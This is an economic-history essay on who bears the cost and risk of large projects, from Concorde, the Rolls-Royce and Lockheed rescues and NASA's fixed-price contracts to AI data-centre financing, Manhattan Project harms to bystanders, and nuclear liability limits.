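Concorde cost British taxpayers about £880 million, according to Owen, while the manufacturers risked little. In 1962 the Cabinet learned that the British firms would contribute about £2 million for buildings and plant, and £14 million towards the extra cost of learning to build the first aircraft. Five years later Trend reported that commercial lenders would supply no more than £20 million of the £140 million Britain needed to finance production, and only with a government guarantee. The government announced a £125 million production loan in 1968 and raised it to £350 million in 1972.

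According to Jock Lowe, a pilot who ran British Airways' Concorde business, the airline paid £160 million for its first five aircraft and so did not get them free. But in 1979 the government let British Airways write off that cost in return for 80 per cent of any future surplus from flying Concorde. No surplus appeared, and the government went on paying the manufacturers to support the aircraft in service. The British and French governments also divided the unsold aircraft between their national airlines.

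In 1984 British Airways bought the spare parts for £16.5 million and took over the support costs, which came to more than £10 million in the first year. In exchange, the government gave up its 80 per cent claim. Brian Walpole, the captain who managed the Concorde fleet, said the airline had been about a month from refusing the deal. He had heard that the government expected it to refuse and to stop flying the aircraft. Air France took over its own support costs in 1987.

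Concorde later made an operating profit for both airlines at premium fares, but only because taxpayers had already paid for the development and the aircraft. British Airways accepted the demand risk after eight years of service, when it knew roughly how many people would fly and what the aircraft cost to run.

Britain also gave up other aircraft it might have built. It left the Airbus programme in 1969. Michell attributes this to Concorde, although ministers also wanted to support the BAC 3-11, a British rival to the Airbus. In December 1970 the Cabinet cancelled the 3-11, partly because it could not afford both that aircraft and Concorde. Britain rejoined Airbus ten years after leaving.

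### Henderson's two errors

In a 1977 article, *Two British Errors*, the economist David Henderson estimated the losses from Concorde and the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor, a British nuclear power station design that the government chose in 1965 over American alternatives. He had been chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s. Kelsey reports that Henderson put the combined loss at £4.4 billion at 1975 prices, or about £33 billion at 2023 prices. This was 12 to 13 times what all British universities spent on research in a year. Henderson described the two programmes as two of the three worst civil investment decisions "in the history of mankind".

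He used cost-benefit analysis, which compares everything a project costs the country with everything the country gains from it. He measured the reactors' loss against a hypothetical case in which Britain had built American light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. His upper estimate of that loss was £2.1 billion, which leaves about £2.3 billion for Concorde. Losses measured this way can be much larger than the cash a government paid, because they include the return the money could have earned elsewhere. At 10 per cent a year, £100 million invested in 1965 would have grown to £259 million by 1975.

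Henderson blamed the way Whitehall took advice. Ministers heard only from state engineers who favoured the projects. Departments kept to their own business out of politeness, so doubts in one did not reach the others. Because advice was anonymous, no official felt personally responsible for it.

Richard Jones, a physicist, defends the gas-cooled reactors in Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, though he accepts that the government managed their construction very badly. The first, Dungeness B, was due in 1970 and opened in 1983, after its cost had more than doubled in real terms. But Jones argues that Henderson underestimated the cost of the alternative, light-water reactors. Henderson's figure implied a price of about £800 million, in 1987 money, for a station the size of Sizewell B, the only such plant Britain built. Sizewell B cost £2 billion. By 2019 the gas-cooled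 reactors were generating about as much low-carbon electricity as all of Britain's wind farms.

Jones is right that Henderson probably overstated the loss, though Sizewell B was a single plant and a series of them might have been cheaper. He also compares the reactors' loss with the £38.3 billion that the government spent, after windfall taxes, on holding down energy bills when gas prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. He puts the reactors' loss at about £30 billion as a comparable share of national income. That comparison is weaker, because most of the energy subsidy went to customers, while a badly built power station wastes labour and materials. Jones accepts that Concorde was unquestionably a commercial failure.

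Kelsey's archival research supports much of Henderson's diagnosis. In 1965 Treasury officials suspected that the comparison favouring the British reactor was biased, but thought they lacked the technical knowledge to challenge it. They did not know that engineers at the Ministry of Power had doubts about the design. Concorde fits the diagnosis less well, because the Treasury objected throughout and in 1970 ministers kept officials' advice from the Cabinet.

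Kelsey disputes Henderson's claim that the government had learned nothing. At the end of 1973 the manufacturers asked for another £150 million to develop a quieter Concorde with a longer range, and forecast at least 130 sales. Officials from five departments and offices rejected the plan and recommended limiting production to 14 aircraft for commercial use, compared with the 150 the government had expected to build in the mid-1960s. In 1977 the Central Policy Review Staff advised that any long-term nuclear programme should use American reactors, which it thought would save £15–20 billion over twenty years. Labour ministers ignored the advice and ordered two more British reactors.

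This is better evidence that officials had learned than that ministers had. Refusing to build more Concordes was also fairly easy once nobody would buy them. But the change lasted. In 1988 a researcher asked Michell, who had by then run the government's civil aircraft division, how it would regard a second supersonic airliner. He said it would be concerned for "the mental and pecuniary health of its proponents".

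## When firms and private investors carry the risk

At the start of 1971 Rolls-Royce was developing two large aircraft engines on opposite terms. The British government covered the rising cost of the Olympus 593, which powered Concorde. Rolls-Royce had agreed to supply the other engine, the RB211, at a fixed price for the TriStar, an airliner that the American company Lockheed was building. Both engines cost far more than their makers had expected. The RB211 bankrupted Rolls-Royce, although the Olympus had overrun by more, according to Tony Benn.

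### The engine that bankrupted Rolls-Royce

Rolls-Royce won the order in 1968 by underbidding the American firms General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. It promised 540 engines at £350,000 each and agreed to pay penalties if they were late, although the design needed technical advances that nobody had yet made. Time's *Rolls-Royce* quotes Lockheed executives as calling it "the best price deal we ever made". The British government offered up to £47 million in "launching aid", its usual way of sharing the cost of developing civil aircraft. That ceiling was about 70 per cent of the expected development cost, and Rolls-Royce had to pay for any overrun beyond it.

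Anthony Barber, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons in February 1971 how the costs had grown. His figures are in Hansard's *Rolls-Royce Limited*.

| Date | Estimated cost of development | Estimated cost of making each engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | £65 million | Contract price £350,000 |
| Autumn 1970 | £135 million | £410,000 |
| February 1971 | At least £170 million | £460,000 |

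By February Rolls-Royce expected to lose £110,000 on each of the 540 engines Lockheed had ordered, or about £60 million in total. Development would cost £123 million more than the launching aid, and delivering six months late would add £50 million in penalties. Together these came to £233 million, more than the £189 million Lockheed had agreed to pay for the whole order. Later sales and spare parts might have recovered some of the development cost, but Rolls-Royce needed the cash immediately.

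The government had already tried to share the overrun. In November 1970 The Economist's *Rolls-Royce Government Bails Out U.K. Industry's Fallen Idol* reported that the City had refused the company £30 million, even though the Governor of the Bank of England backed the request. Ministers then offered another £42 million and the banks £18 million, but the government insisted that independent accountants examine the company first. They had not finished when the new management reported, in late January, that it could not meet the delivery dates. Neither the government nor the banks paid any of the £60 million.

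On 4 February the board asked for a receiver, who takes over a bankrupt company's assets on behalf of its lenders. Benn, who had encouraged the Lockheed contract as a minister, now asked why the government could not cover the RB211's rising cost as it did the Olympus's. Frederick Corfield, the Minister of Aviation Supply, replied that the RB211 contract was a commercial one between two companies. He said that continuing would take about £150 million of public money, and that Lockheed might still bring large claims for late delivery (Hansard, 1971).

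But ministers would not let the factories close. Barber said that many Royal Air Force aircraft could not fly without Rolls-Royce engines. The government therefore bought the engine divisions rather than the company's shares, because buying the shares would have meant taking on its debts and the Lockheed contract. Jeremy Thorpe, the Liberal leader, warned that keeping the useful parts and leaving an empty company to default would come "perilously close to using a legal device to avoid paying one's debts".

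The shareholders, who had the last claim on what was left, included pension funds and the company's own workers, who held about £2 million of the shares.

The new state-owned company then got better terms. Lockheed agreed to drop the penalties and pay about £50 million more for the first 555 engines, or £90,000 each. The government expected to spend £100 million on finishing development and about £30 million on production losses (Hansard, 1971). Three years later Benn, in office again, put the cost to the government since the bankruptcy at £142 million (Hansard, 1974). Together with the £47 million of launching aid, this was four times what taxpayers had originally promised. They would get some of it back, since the company agreed to pay the government 7 per cent of the price of each later engine of that type.

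### Lockheed's two rescues

Lockheed had made the same kind of promise to its own customer. In 1965 it won the contract to build the C-5A, the world's largest aircraft, for the US Air Force. The Pentagon was trying a new method, total package procurement, in which firms bid for research, development and production together. Under separate contracts, a firm can bid low for development and recover the loss on production, when it no longer has any competitors. A single price prevents this, but it requires firms to price the production of an aircraft that has not yet been built. According to EBSCO, the officials who compared the bids preferred Boeing's design, but their superiors overruled them and chose Lockheed.

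As Lockheed's costs rose, the Air Force raised the contract's ceiling price by about $557 million between February 1970 and May 1971, according to GAO. The Defense Department then converted the contract to cost reimbursement, fearing that Lockheed would run out of money before it finished the aircraft.

Time's *Lockheed's Rough Ride with Rolls-Royce* describes the settlement, which Lockheed had accepted three days before Rolls-Royce collapsed. The government would pay whatever it took to complete 81 aircraft, an amount then estimated at $3.7 billion. Lockheed accepted a loss of $200 million and could pay half of it in instalments of as little as $10 million a year from 1974. GAO reported that the settlement also freed the company from correcting certain defects, at a time when tests had already shown signs of cracking in the wings. Because Lockheed's loss was fixed, its share of each further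 dollar of cost (s in the contract formula) was zero.

Lockheed still needed money for the TriStar. GAO's *Implementation Of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* reports that Lockheed had $652 million tied up in the airliner and had already borrowed $400 million from 24 banks. After Rolls-Royce failed, the banks would not lend more unless the government guaranteed repayment, and the British government would not pay for the engine unless Washington supported Lockheed. In August 1971 Congress authorised guarantees of up to $250 million. The new loan also depended on British support for the engine and on the airlines confirming their orders. The airlines agreed to advance another $100 million.

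David Packard, the Pentagon's deputy head, testified in favour of the guarantee without much enthusiasm. Time reported that he warned against setting a precedent of helping "any company that gets into trouble". He also told senators that a Lockheed bankruptcy would cause the Pentagon "troublesome" problems but not a "disaster". Rival firms were already working out which parts of Lockheed they might buy. His testimony suggests that the government could have let the company fail and still obtained its aircraft and missiles.

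The guarantee ended well for the Treasury. Elmer Staats, the head of GAO, reported the final accounts in *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1978). Lockheed's guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in 1974. In October 1977 the company replaced it with ordinary bank credit, and the government was left with $30.5 million, mostly from fees. No other company had applied for a guarantee under the Act.

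That profit does not show that the fee covered the government's risk. Lockheed paid 2.3 per cent a year on the guaranteed loans. If a bankruptcy sale would have recovered half of the loans, the fee covered the expected loss only if the chance of bankruptcy was below 4.6 per cent a year. The banks knew the company well and would not lend on those terms without a guarantee, so they probably thought the chance was higher.

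### Why the losses came back

A fixed price protects the customer only as far as the firm can pay. Suppose a job is equally likely to cost £150 million or £350 million. A firm with plenty of capital has to bid at least £250 million to break even on average. A weaker firm, whose owners have only £50 million to lose, can bid £200 million. It makes £50 million if the job costs £150 million, and its owners lose £50 million if the job costs £350 million, so on average they break even. The weaker firm wins the contract, but if the job costs £350 million, somebody else has to find the remaining £100 million. That happens half the time, so the average cost to others is £50 million, the amount by which the weaker firm undercut its rival.

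The creditors and the customer would normally absorb the £100 million, but they can pass it on to taxpayers if the government can't do without the firm. Britain needed engines for its air force, and the Nixon administration decided months before the guarantee that it could not let Lockheed, the largest US defence contractor with 85,000 employees, go bankrupt. A firm in that position can take on more risk than it otherwise could, and its lenders have less reason to stop it.

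A government can keep a company's factories open and still let its owners take losses, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce. Those losses give other firms' shareholders and lenders a reason to be careful, but this approach also hurts suppliers and employees who had no say in the contract. The US government kept Lockheed's shareholders in place and barred the company from paying cash dividends without permission. That was less disruptive, but it did less to discourage firms from bidding too low in the future.

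### Cargo and crews for the space station

NASA returned to fixed prices in 2006, when it needed new ways to supply the International Space Station after the space shuttle retired. It paid firms a set amount for each agreed milestone they reached, such as a design review, a test flight or raising a certain sum from private investors. By NASA's account, it paid SpaceX $396 million under this programme, and SpaceX put in about $450 million of its own. Another firm, Rocketplane Kistler, could not raise the private money it had promised. NASA ended its agreement with the firm in 2007, after paying $32 million of a possible $207 million.

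SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the International Space Station in 2012. The year before, NASA had used its standard cost model to estimate that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket by the agency's usual methods would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX had spent about $400 million. Cost models can be badly wrong about a new kind of company, but model error is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

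In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts. According to *Boeing's Starliner Losses Reach $2 Billion* (2025), NASA and the companies shared the development costs. The companies kept ownership of their spacecraft, and NASA promised to buy a certain number of flights. NASA expected the companies to find other customers too.

| | SpaceX (Dragon) | Boeing (Starliner) |
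|---|---|---|
| Contract, 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Estimated price per seat, 2019 | $55 million | $90 million |
| First uncrewed test | 2019, successful | 2019, with serious faults; repeated in 2022 |
| First flight with a crew | 2020 | 2024 |
| Position in September 2026 | About to launch its 14th crew for NASA | No crew to fly again until 2028 |

In June 2024 Starliner took two astronauts to the station for a planned eight-day stay. Its thrusters malfunctioned on the way, and NASA decided not to bring the astronauts home in it. They returned in a SpaceX capsule nine months later.

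By the end of 2024 Boeing had lost just under $2 billion on Starliner, nearly half the value of its contract. NASA would have paid that money under a cost-reimbursement contract. Boeing was large enough to survive the loss, but Starliner was one of five fixed-price contracts that together cost the company $5 billion in 2024. Boeing also bore demand risk, because it had spent about $400 million in advance on work for future contracts and might owe suppliers $150 million for Starliner flights that NASA had not yet authorised.

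SpaceX had the same kind of contract as Boeing and a smaller budget, but its capsule worked and Boeing's did not, so the type of contract does not explain the difference. Under the contract, Boeing had to pay for its failure, and NASA could hold the company to that because SpaceX was already flying NASA's astronauts.

Even so, some of the cost came back to NASA, which had agreed to pay Boeing up to $287 million above the fixed prices to avoid a gap between flights. In 2019 NASA's inspector general judged the extra payment unnecessary because NASA could have bought seats on Russia's Soyuz capsule. SpaceDaily's *Audit criticizes NASA for payments to Boeing in human spaceflight program* noted that NASA had not discussed alternatives with SpaceX.

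In September 2026 NASA committed another $359 million to Starliner, for safety improvements and for certifying a new rocket to launch it. ABC News' *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (2026) attributes the timing to SpaceX's plan to retire Dragon within a few years and concentrate on Starship, whose spacecraft is too big to dock with the station. Boeing's capsule would then be the only American one NASA could use to reach the station. The new money is less than a fifth of what Boeing has lost, and part of it pays for work outside the original plan, but NASA's bargaining position will weaken as Dragon's retirement approaches.

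NASA has also used fixed prices for less familiar work, with worse results. It hired Axiom to develop spacesuits and rent them to the agency. Ex Terra's *NASA OIG* reports that auditors concluded this kind of contract did not suit a product still in development. The schedule was less than half as long as such projects usually take. With typical delays, neither of Axiom's two suits would be ready until 2031, after NASA expects to have closed the space station. NASA OIG also found that NASA grew more cautious about small robotic Moon landers as it came to depend on particular flights, and that this caution raised costs and delayed deliveries.

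### Artemis

Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, uses both types of contract. NASA reimburses its contractors' costs for the main rocket, the Space Launch System, and for the Orion capsule. It pays fixed prices to SpaceX and Blue Origin for the landers, which the companies will own.

Orion's overrun was 51 per cent, but the March 2026 audit quoted in NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026) found that the price of SpaceX's lander contract had grown by 6 per cent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 per cent. NASA OIG put the landers' cost at nearly $7 billion since 2019 and expected more than $18 billion by 2030.

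These percentages exclude any overruns the two companies have covered themselves, as well as delay, which NASA bears under either type of contract. The auditors found that SpaceX's lander would not be ready for the landing planned for June 2027. NASA has since changed that flight, Artemis III, to a test in Earth orbit and now plans the landing for Artemis IV in 2028. Starship, on which SpaceX's lander is based, did not reach orbit until 28 September 2026.

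The safety risk that Ramey saw in letting contractors profit from lower costs applies to the landers too. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that auditors were concerned that the landers' uncrewed test flights will not closely match the crewed flights. They were also unsure whether the crew could steer Starship by hand, as NASA requires.

The government-run side of Artemis has shrunk. In February 2026 NASA announced a reorganisation, and it plans to cancel or repurpose four systems with contracts worth $5.9 billion: a new upper stage for the rocket, an adapter for its cargo, a launch tower, and a living module for a station near the Moon. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects After Mission Termination* (2026) reports billions of dollars in cost increases and years of delay across these systems. Cost reimbursement cannot fully explain the increases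 and delays, because the living module had a fixed-price contract.

Artemis should still cost much less than Apollo. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to the first landing, and projects that Artemis will cost $105 billion by 2028. The Artemis figure covers only NASA's spending since 2017, so it omits earlier spending on the capsule and rocket, as well as any money from outside NASA.

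Fixed prices probably explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that Artemis could use an existing space industry and facilities, which Apollo had to build from nothing. Congress also spent more slowly on Artemis, at about $6 billion a year, compared with about $42 billion in Apollo's peak year. If the landing happens on time, Artemis will have taken 11 years to reach the Moon, compared with eight for Apollo.

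### Private money for AI

Private companies are paying for most of the data centres that run artificial intelligence. By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, roughly ten times Apollo's total cost. This is Bloomberg's count, reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), and it includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

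If demand fell short, shareholders would lose first. Chip stocks already lost a quarter of their value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors were worried about financing and about whether AI would earn enough, but a fall in share prices does not show that customers have stopped buying.

Lenders would be next to bear losses. Landlords would be safe with a tenant as rich as Microsoft, but more exposed to one like OpenAI, which reportedly made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

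Electricity customers could lose too, because utilities build power stations and lines for data centres and recover the cost through everyone's bills. Households may then pay for capacity that nobody uses. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years.

The argument over federal help became public in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a government "backstop" could make data centres easier to finance. She then said the company was not seeking one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. But a month earlier OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres,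 which would also move some of the cost to taxpayers. Lockheed had no promise of a rescue when it began the TriStar, but it later received federal loan guarantees.

Under some proposals, the state would pay directly. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It recommended long-term federal contracts for AI and data-centre companies, which would reduce the risk that demand for their services falls short.

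A year later, President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission also invoked the Manhattan Project. It directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into an AI system for research. The order provided no money, but in December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the work, about a ten-thousandth of what the five companies have committed.

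## Harm to people who had no part in the decision

A large project can also injure people who had no say in it. The Manhattan Project built atomic bombs to kill, and they killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The project also harmed Americans unintentionally, and its managers hid the danger from many of them.

### A risk no insurer could price

DuPont's contract to build the plutonium plant at Hanford included an indemnity. Groves explained why in a passage from his memoirs reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025). Insurers normally share large risks with other insurers, and each would have needed to know what it was covering, which would have spread the secret. Groves thought no group of companies could have written the policy even after full disclosure, because nobody knew how likely an accident was,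 how much damage it might do or how many years might pass before people fell ill. He had in mind the workers who painted watch dials with luminous paint during the First World War, whose injuries took years to appear.

The government therefore took on the whole risk. The Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985), written for the Department of Energy, quotes DuPont's letter contract, which covered deaths, injuries and property damage "of any kind and for any cause whatsoever". For claims short of a catastrophe, the government set up a fund that DuPont controlled, so that money would still be available many years later. Officials had to approve every payment.

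This settled who would pay a claim, but people had to know what had hurt them before they could make one. At least 14 commercial firms shaped uranium metal for the reactors, often at weekends when their factories were otherwise closed. Some firms put their workers in contact with the uranium before anyone had explained the hazard, and some never heard about the hazard. One purchase order called the uranium "special metal". The project's doctors still visited the factories, sampled the air and arranged medical examinations, so the workers had some protection from a danger their employers knew little about.

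The University of Chicago's subcontractors received their indemnity through a clause tying their agreements to the university's main contract, which they could not read because its terms were secret. The promise still proved useful in 1985, when The Aerospace Corporation cited the indemnities and the secrecy as grounds for the government to clean up the old factories.

Between 1945 and 1947, project doctors also injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it. Almost none of the patients gave informed consent.

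### Thirty days to leave

In early 1943 the Army took over the land around Hanford. It evicted about 1,500 people, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, or about 2,000, according to another Park Service page. Some had 30 days to leave. The Army also barred the Yakama, Umatilla, Nez Perce and Wanapum peoples from land they had always used.

In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Evicted from the Land*, Annette Heriford recalls that the government offered her family $1,700 for a thirty-acre farm on which the pump alone had cost $895. The narrator gives a general price of 25 cents an acre, which conflicts with the offer she describes, about $57 an acre. Many owners went to court, and Gosling reports that the Army settled with them because it cared more about time than money. Landowners could use that urgency to get a better price. The tribes, who lost access to land they did not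 hold by individual title, had much less bargaining power.

### Fallout from Trinity

Nobody warned the people living near the Trinity test of July 1945, and the Army falsely said that an ammunition store had exploded. According to the U.S. Centers for Disease Control, officials did not evacuate residents or tell them afterwards about the health hazards, and exposure rates in public areas reached 10,000 times today's limit. Tina Cordova, a cancer survivor who campaigns for people from the area, quoted the agency in a paper she gave the U.S. House of Representatives (2021).

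That figure is a rate, and fallout decays quickly. As a rule of thumb, the radiation falls tenfold whenever the time since the explosion increases sevenfold, so the rate measured at three hours drops to a tenth by 21 hours and a hundredth after about six days. The total dose depended on how long people stayed and on whether they breathed the dust or swallowed it in water, milk and garden vegetables. *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model* states that Los Alamos reported on contamination across New Mexico but marked the report secret.

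Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, combined hourly weather records with a model of drifting particles and found that the fallout reached 46 states within ten days. Film packaging made in Indiana and Iowa in 1945 was contaminated, which supports the finding that the fallout travelled long distances. The amounts deposited are less certain than the route. When the team checked its method on Nevada tests of the same type, 97 per cent of its county estimates were within a factor of ten of earlier estimates, but only 59 per cent were within a factor of two.

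Illness is even harder to estimate. The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2020 that the test had probably caused some extra cancers, especially in the thyroid, and that doses were largest in Torrance and Guadalupe counties, according to Associated Press' *Study* (2020). The institute could not check its cancer estimate against the number of people who fell ill, because New Mexico has no comprehensive cancer data for the first decades after the test, according to another Associated Press report. Most cancers among the people exposed probably had other causes.

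### Hanford's neighbours

Between 1944 and 1951 Hanford released roughly 730,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, compared with about 20 curies from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. In December 1949 the operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The iodine settled on pasture, passed into milk and collected in the thyroid glands of the children who drank it. Their families learned of the releases in 1986, when the Department of Energy made its files public.

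Researchers later examined about 3,400 people who had lived near the site as children and found that thyroid disease was no more common among those with higher estimated doses. This is evidence against a large effect, but the estimates relied partly on what families remembered about milk drunk some 50 years earlier, and random errors of that kind tend to make a real link harder to detect.

From 1990, thousands of neighbours sued DuPont and the other firms that had run Hanford. The government had promised indemnities to get the plant built, and under them it paid the firms' lawyers to contest the neighbours' claims. The last cases were not settled until 2015.

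### Paying without proof

To win in an ordinary court, fallout victims must show that the defendant more likely than not caused their injury, and they rarely can. Suppose 10,000 people live under the fallout, 4,000 of them would get cancer anyway, and the radiation adds 100 cases. The chance that fallout caused any one patient's cancer is then 2.4 per cent, so all 4,100 lose in court, including the 100 it harmed. A government that wants to pay the 100 has to pay all 4,100, which at $100,000 each costs $410 million instead of $10 million.

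Under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, claimants did not have to prove what caused their illness. They had to show that they had lived or worked in a specified place during a specified period and later developed a disease on the Act's list. The Act covered people downwind of the Nevada tests, workers at test sites and uranium miners, but not people who lived near the Trinity test. By the time Congress let it expire in 2024, it had paid $2.6 billion to 41,000 claimants, according to Texas Public Radio (2025), or about $63,000 each.

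Attempts to renew it failed in 2024 and again in 2025. It then passed as part of a much larger tax and spending bill, which the Senate approved by 51 votes to 50 and President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, as Kimball (2025), in *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*, reports. It now runs to 2028. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) sets out the main changes:

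| Group | Before | From July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People downwind of tests | $50,000; New Mexico excluded | $100,000; includes anyone who lived in New Mexico for a year between 1944 and 1962 |
| Workers present at tests | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Uranium miners | $100,000, for work up to 1971 | $100,000, for work up to 1990 and more diseases |

Native News Online gives the new date for miners, which matters greatly to the Navajo Nation because many of them lived there. The law also added communities in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska, but not the people downwind of Hanford.

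The increase is smaller than it looks because consumer prices in 2025 were almost two and a half times what they were in 1990. The original $50,000 is equivalent to about $120,000 today, and the miners' payment has lost more than half its value. The Institute for Policy Studies' *More Americans Can Get Compensated for Nuclear Poisoning* also objects that the same bill cut Medicaid, the public health insurance that many claimants depend on.

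Cordova expects tens of thousands of New Mexicans to qualify for compensation, but she told the Albuquerque Journal that nobody can count them because the government "has never, ever assessed the damage" (*As Trinity test anniversary looms, downwinders grateful for big political win*). Many of the people with the strongest claims died during the 80 years before New Mexico became eligible.

### The clean-up bill

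Hanford made plutonium until the late 1980s and left about 55 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste in 177 tanks. GAO's *Hanford Cleanup* gives the Department of Energy's latest estimate, from 2025, that finishing the cleanup will cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, with active work until 2086. The department had already spent $65 billion, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*.

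Hanford's wartime cost of $390 million is about $7 billion in today's money, so the clean-up will cost at least 50 times as much. Most of the waste comes from the Cold War, so the Manhattan Project's managers are not responsible for all of it. But they chose to store liquid waste in underground tanks and leave the problem for later.

The range may change again. GAO reports that officials have not yet settled on final remedies at several sites, and that filling emptied Hanford tanks with grout, a kind of cement, could save $18 billion. Spread over 60 years, even $589 billion comes to only about $29 a year per American. But many of the people who will pay were born long after the decisions that created the waste and had no say in them.

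### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, when a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design, Edward Teller raised the possibility of an accident that would have harmed everybody. He asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the planet. Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel to Michigan and consult Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that experiments would be needed to rule out such a reaction.

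Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked through the problem at Berkeley and found such a reaction extremely improbable. Nautilus quotes him as saying in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". Before Trinity, however, nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the test. It compares two rates. Fusing nitrogen releases energy, up to 17.7 million electronvolts for each pair of nuclei. Hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape through air that is transparent to them. A fire can spread only if

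energy released by fusion > energy lost as radiation

Where the physicists were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous case. For example, they supposed that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as often as their size allows. Even so, they found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), notes that the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at its lowest, which the physicists found uncomfortably small. But this was at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they were considering could make the air.

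The report's last paragraph, which Wellerstein quotes on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, is more cautious than the rest. It concludes that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable". In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge, who were not told the purpose of their work, measured the reaction and found it less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979 two weapons scientists calculated that a fusion reaction could spread through the oceans only if they held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

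### Three in a million

The public heard of the question in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. A later retelling, Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

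Bethe rejected it altogether. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated it in 1975, Bethe answered that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He had been a little less absolute after the war, when he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the subject and played down how much it had worried people in 1945.

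Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability, nor anything from which to derive one. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton must have made the figure up. Yet Compton never corrected Buck, although her article portrayed him as gambling with human life on a published number. The most likely explanation is that the figure did not come from the calculation, but that Compton did regard a risk of about that size as tolerable in a war against Germany.

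A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is not an obviously small risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so it amounts to some 7,000 deaths on average, not counting people who would have been born later. Kent argued that, to be consistent with the rules that protect the public from radiation, the chance of a global catastrophe should be no more than about one in a million billion a year.

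No calculation on paper could reach that standard. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that an expert's figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) · P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) · P(flawed)

Suppose the physicists' argument, if sound, ruled out igniting the atmosphere, so the only risk was that the argument was flawed. If there was one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and one in a thousand that such a flaw would have meant disaster, the total risk was still one in a million. Later measurements and independent recalculations have cut the chance of a flaw to almost nothing, but in July 1945 the physicists had only their theory.

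Spreading this risk across more people did not make it smaller for any of them, since each stood to lose everything. Compensation would have been impossible because no one would have survived to receive it. A few scientists on one side of a war judged the risk acceptable, but everyone in neutral and enemy countries bore it too. The physicist Percy Bridgman raised much the same objection in 1946, before a planned underwater test. He doubted any argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe", and warned that the public might turn against science if it learned how the decision had been made.

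### A limit on nuclear liability

Private companies that wanted to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s faced the same problem as DuPont. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, and insurers would cover only $60 million. Reactor manufacturers told Congress that they would not go ahead on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the owner of a large reactor to buy what insurance there was, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped everyone's combined liability at $560 million, 8 per cent of the damage in the study's worst case.

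Congress has since replaced the government's share with a levy on the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident every reactor owner in the country must contribute, which brings the limit to about $16 billion. If damages exceed that limit, Congress must consider what else to do, but the law does not guarantee the injured any more money.

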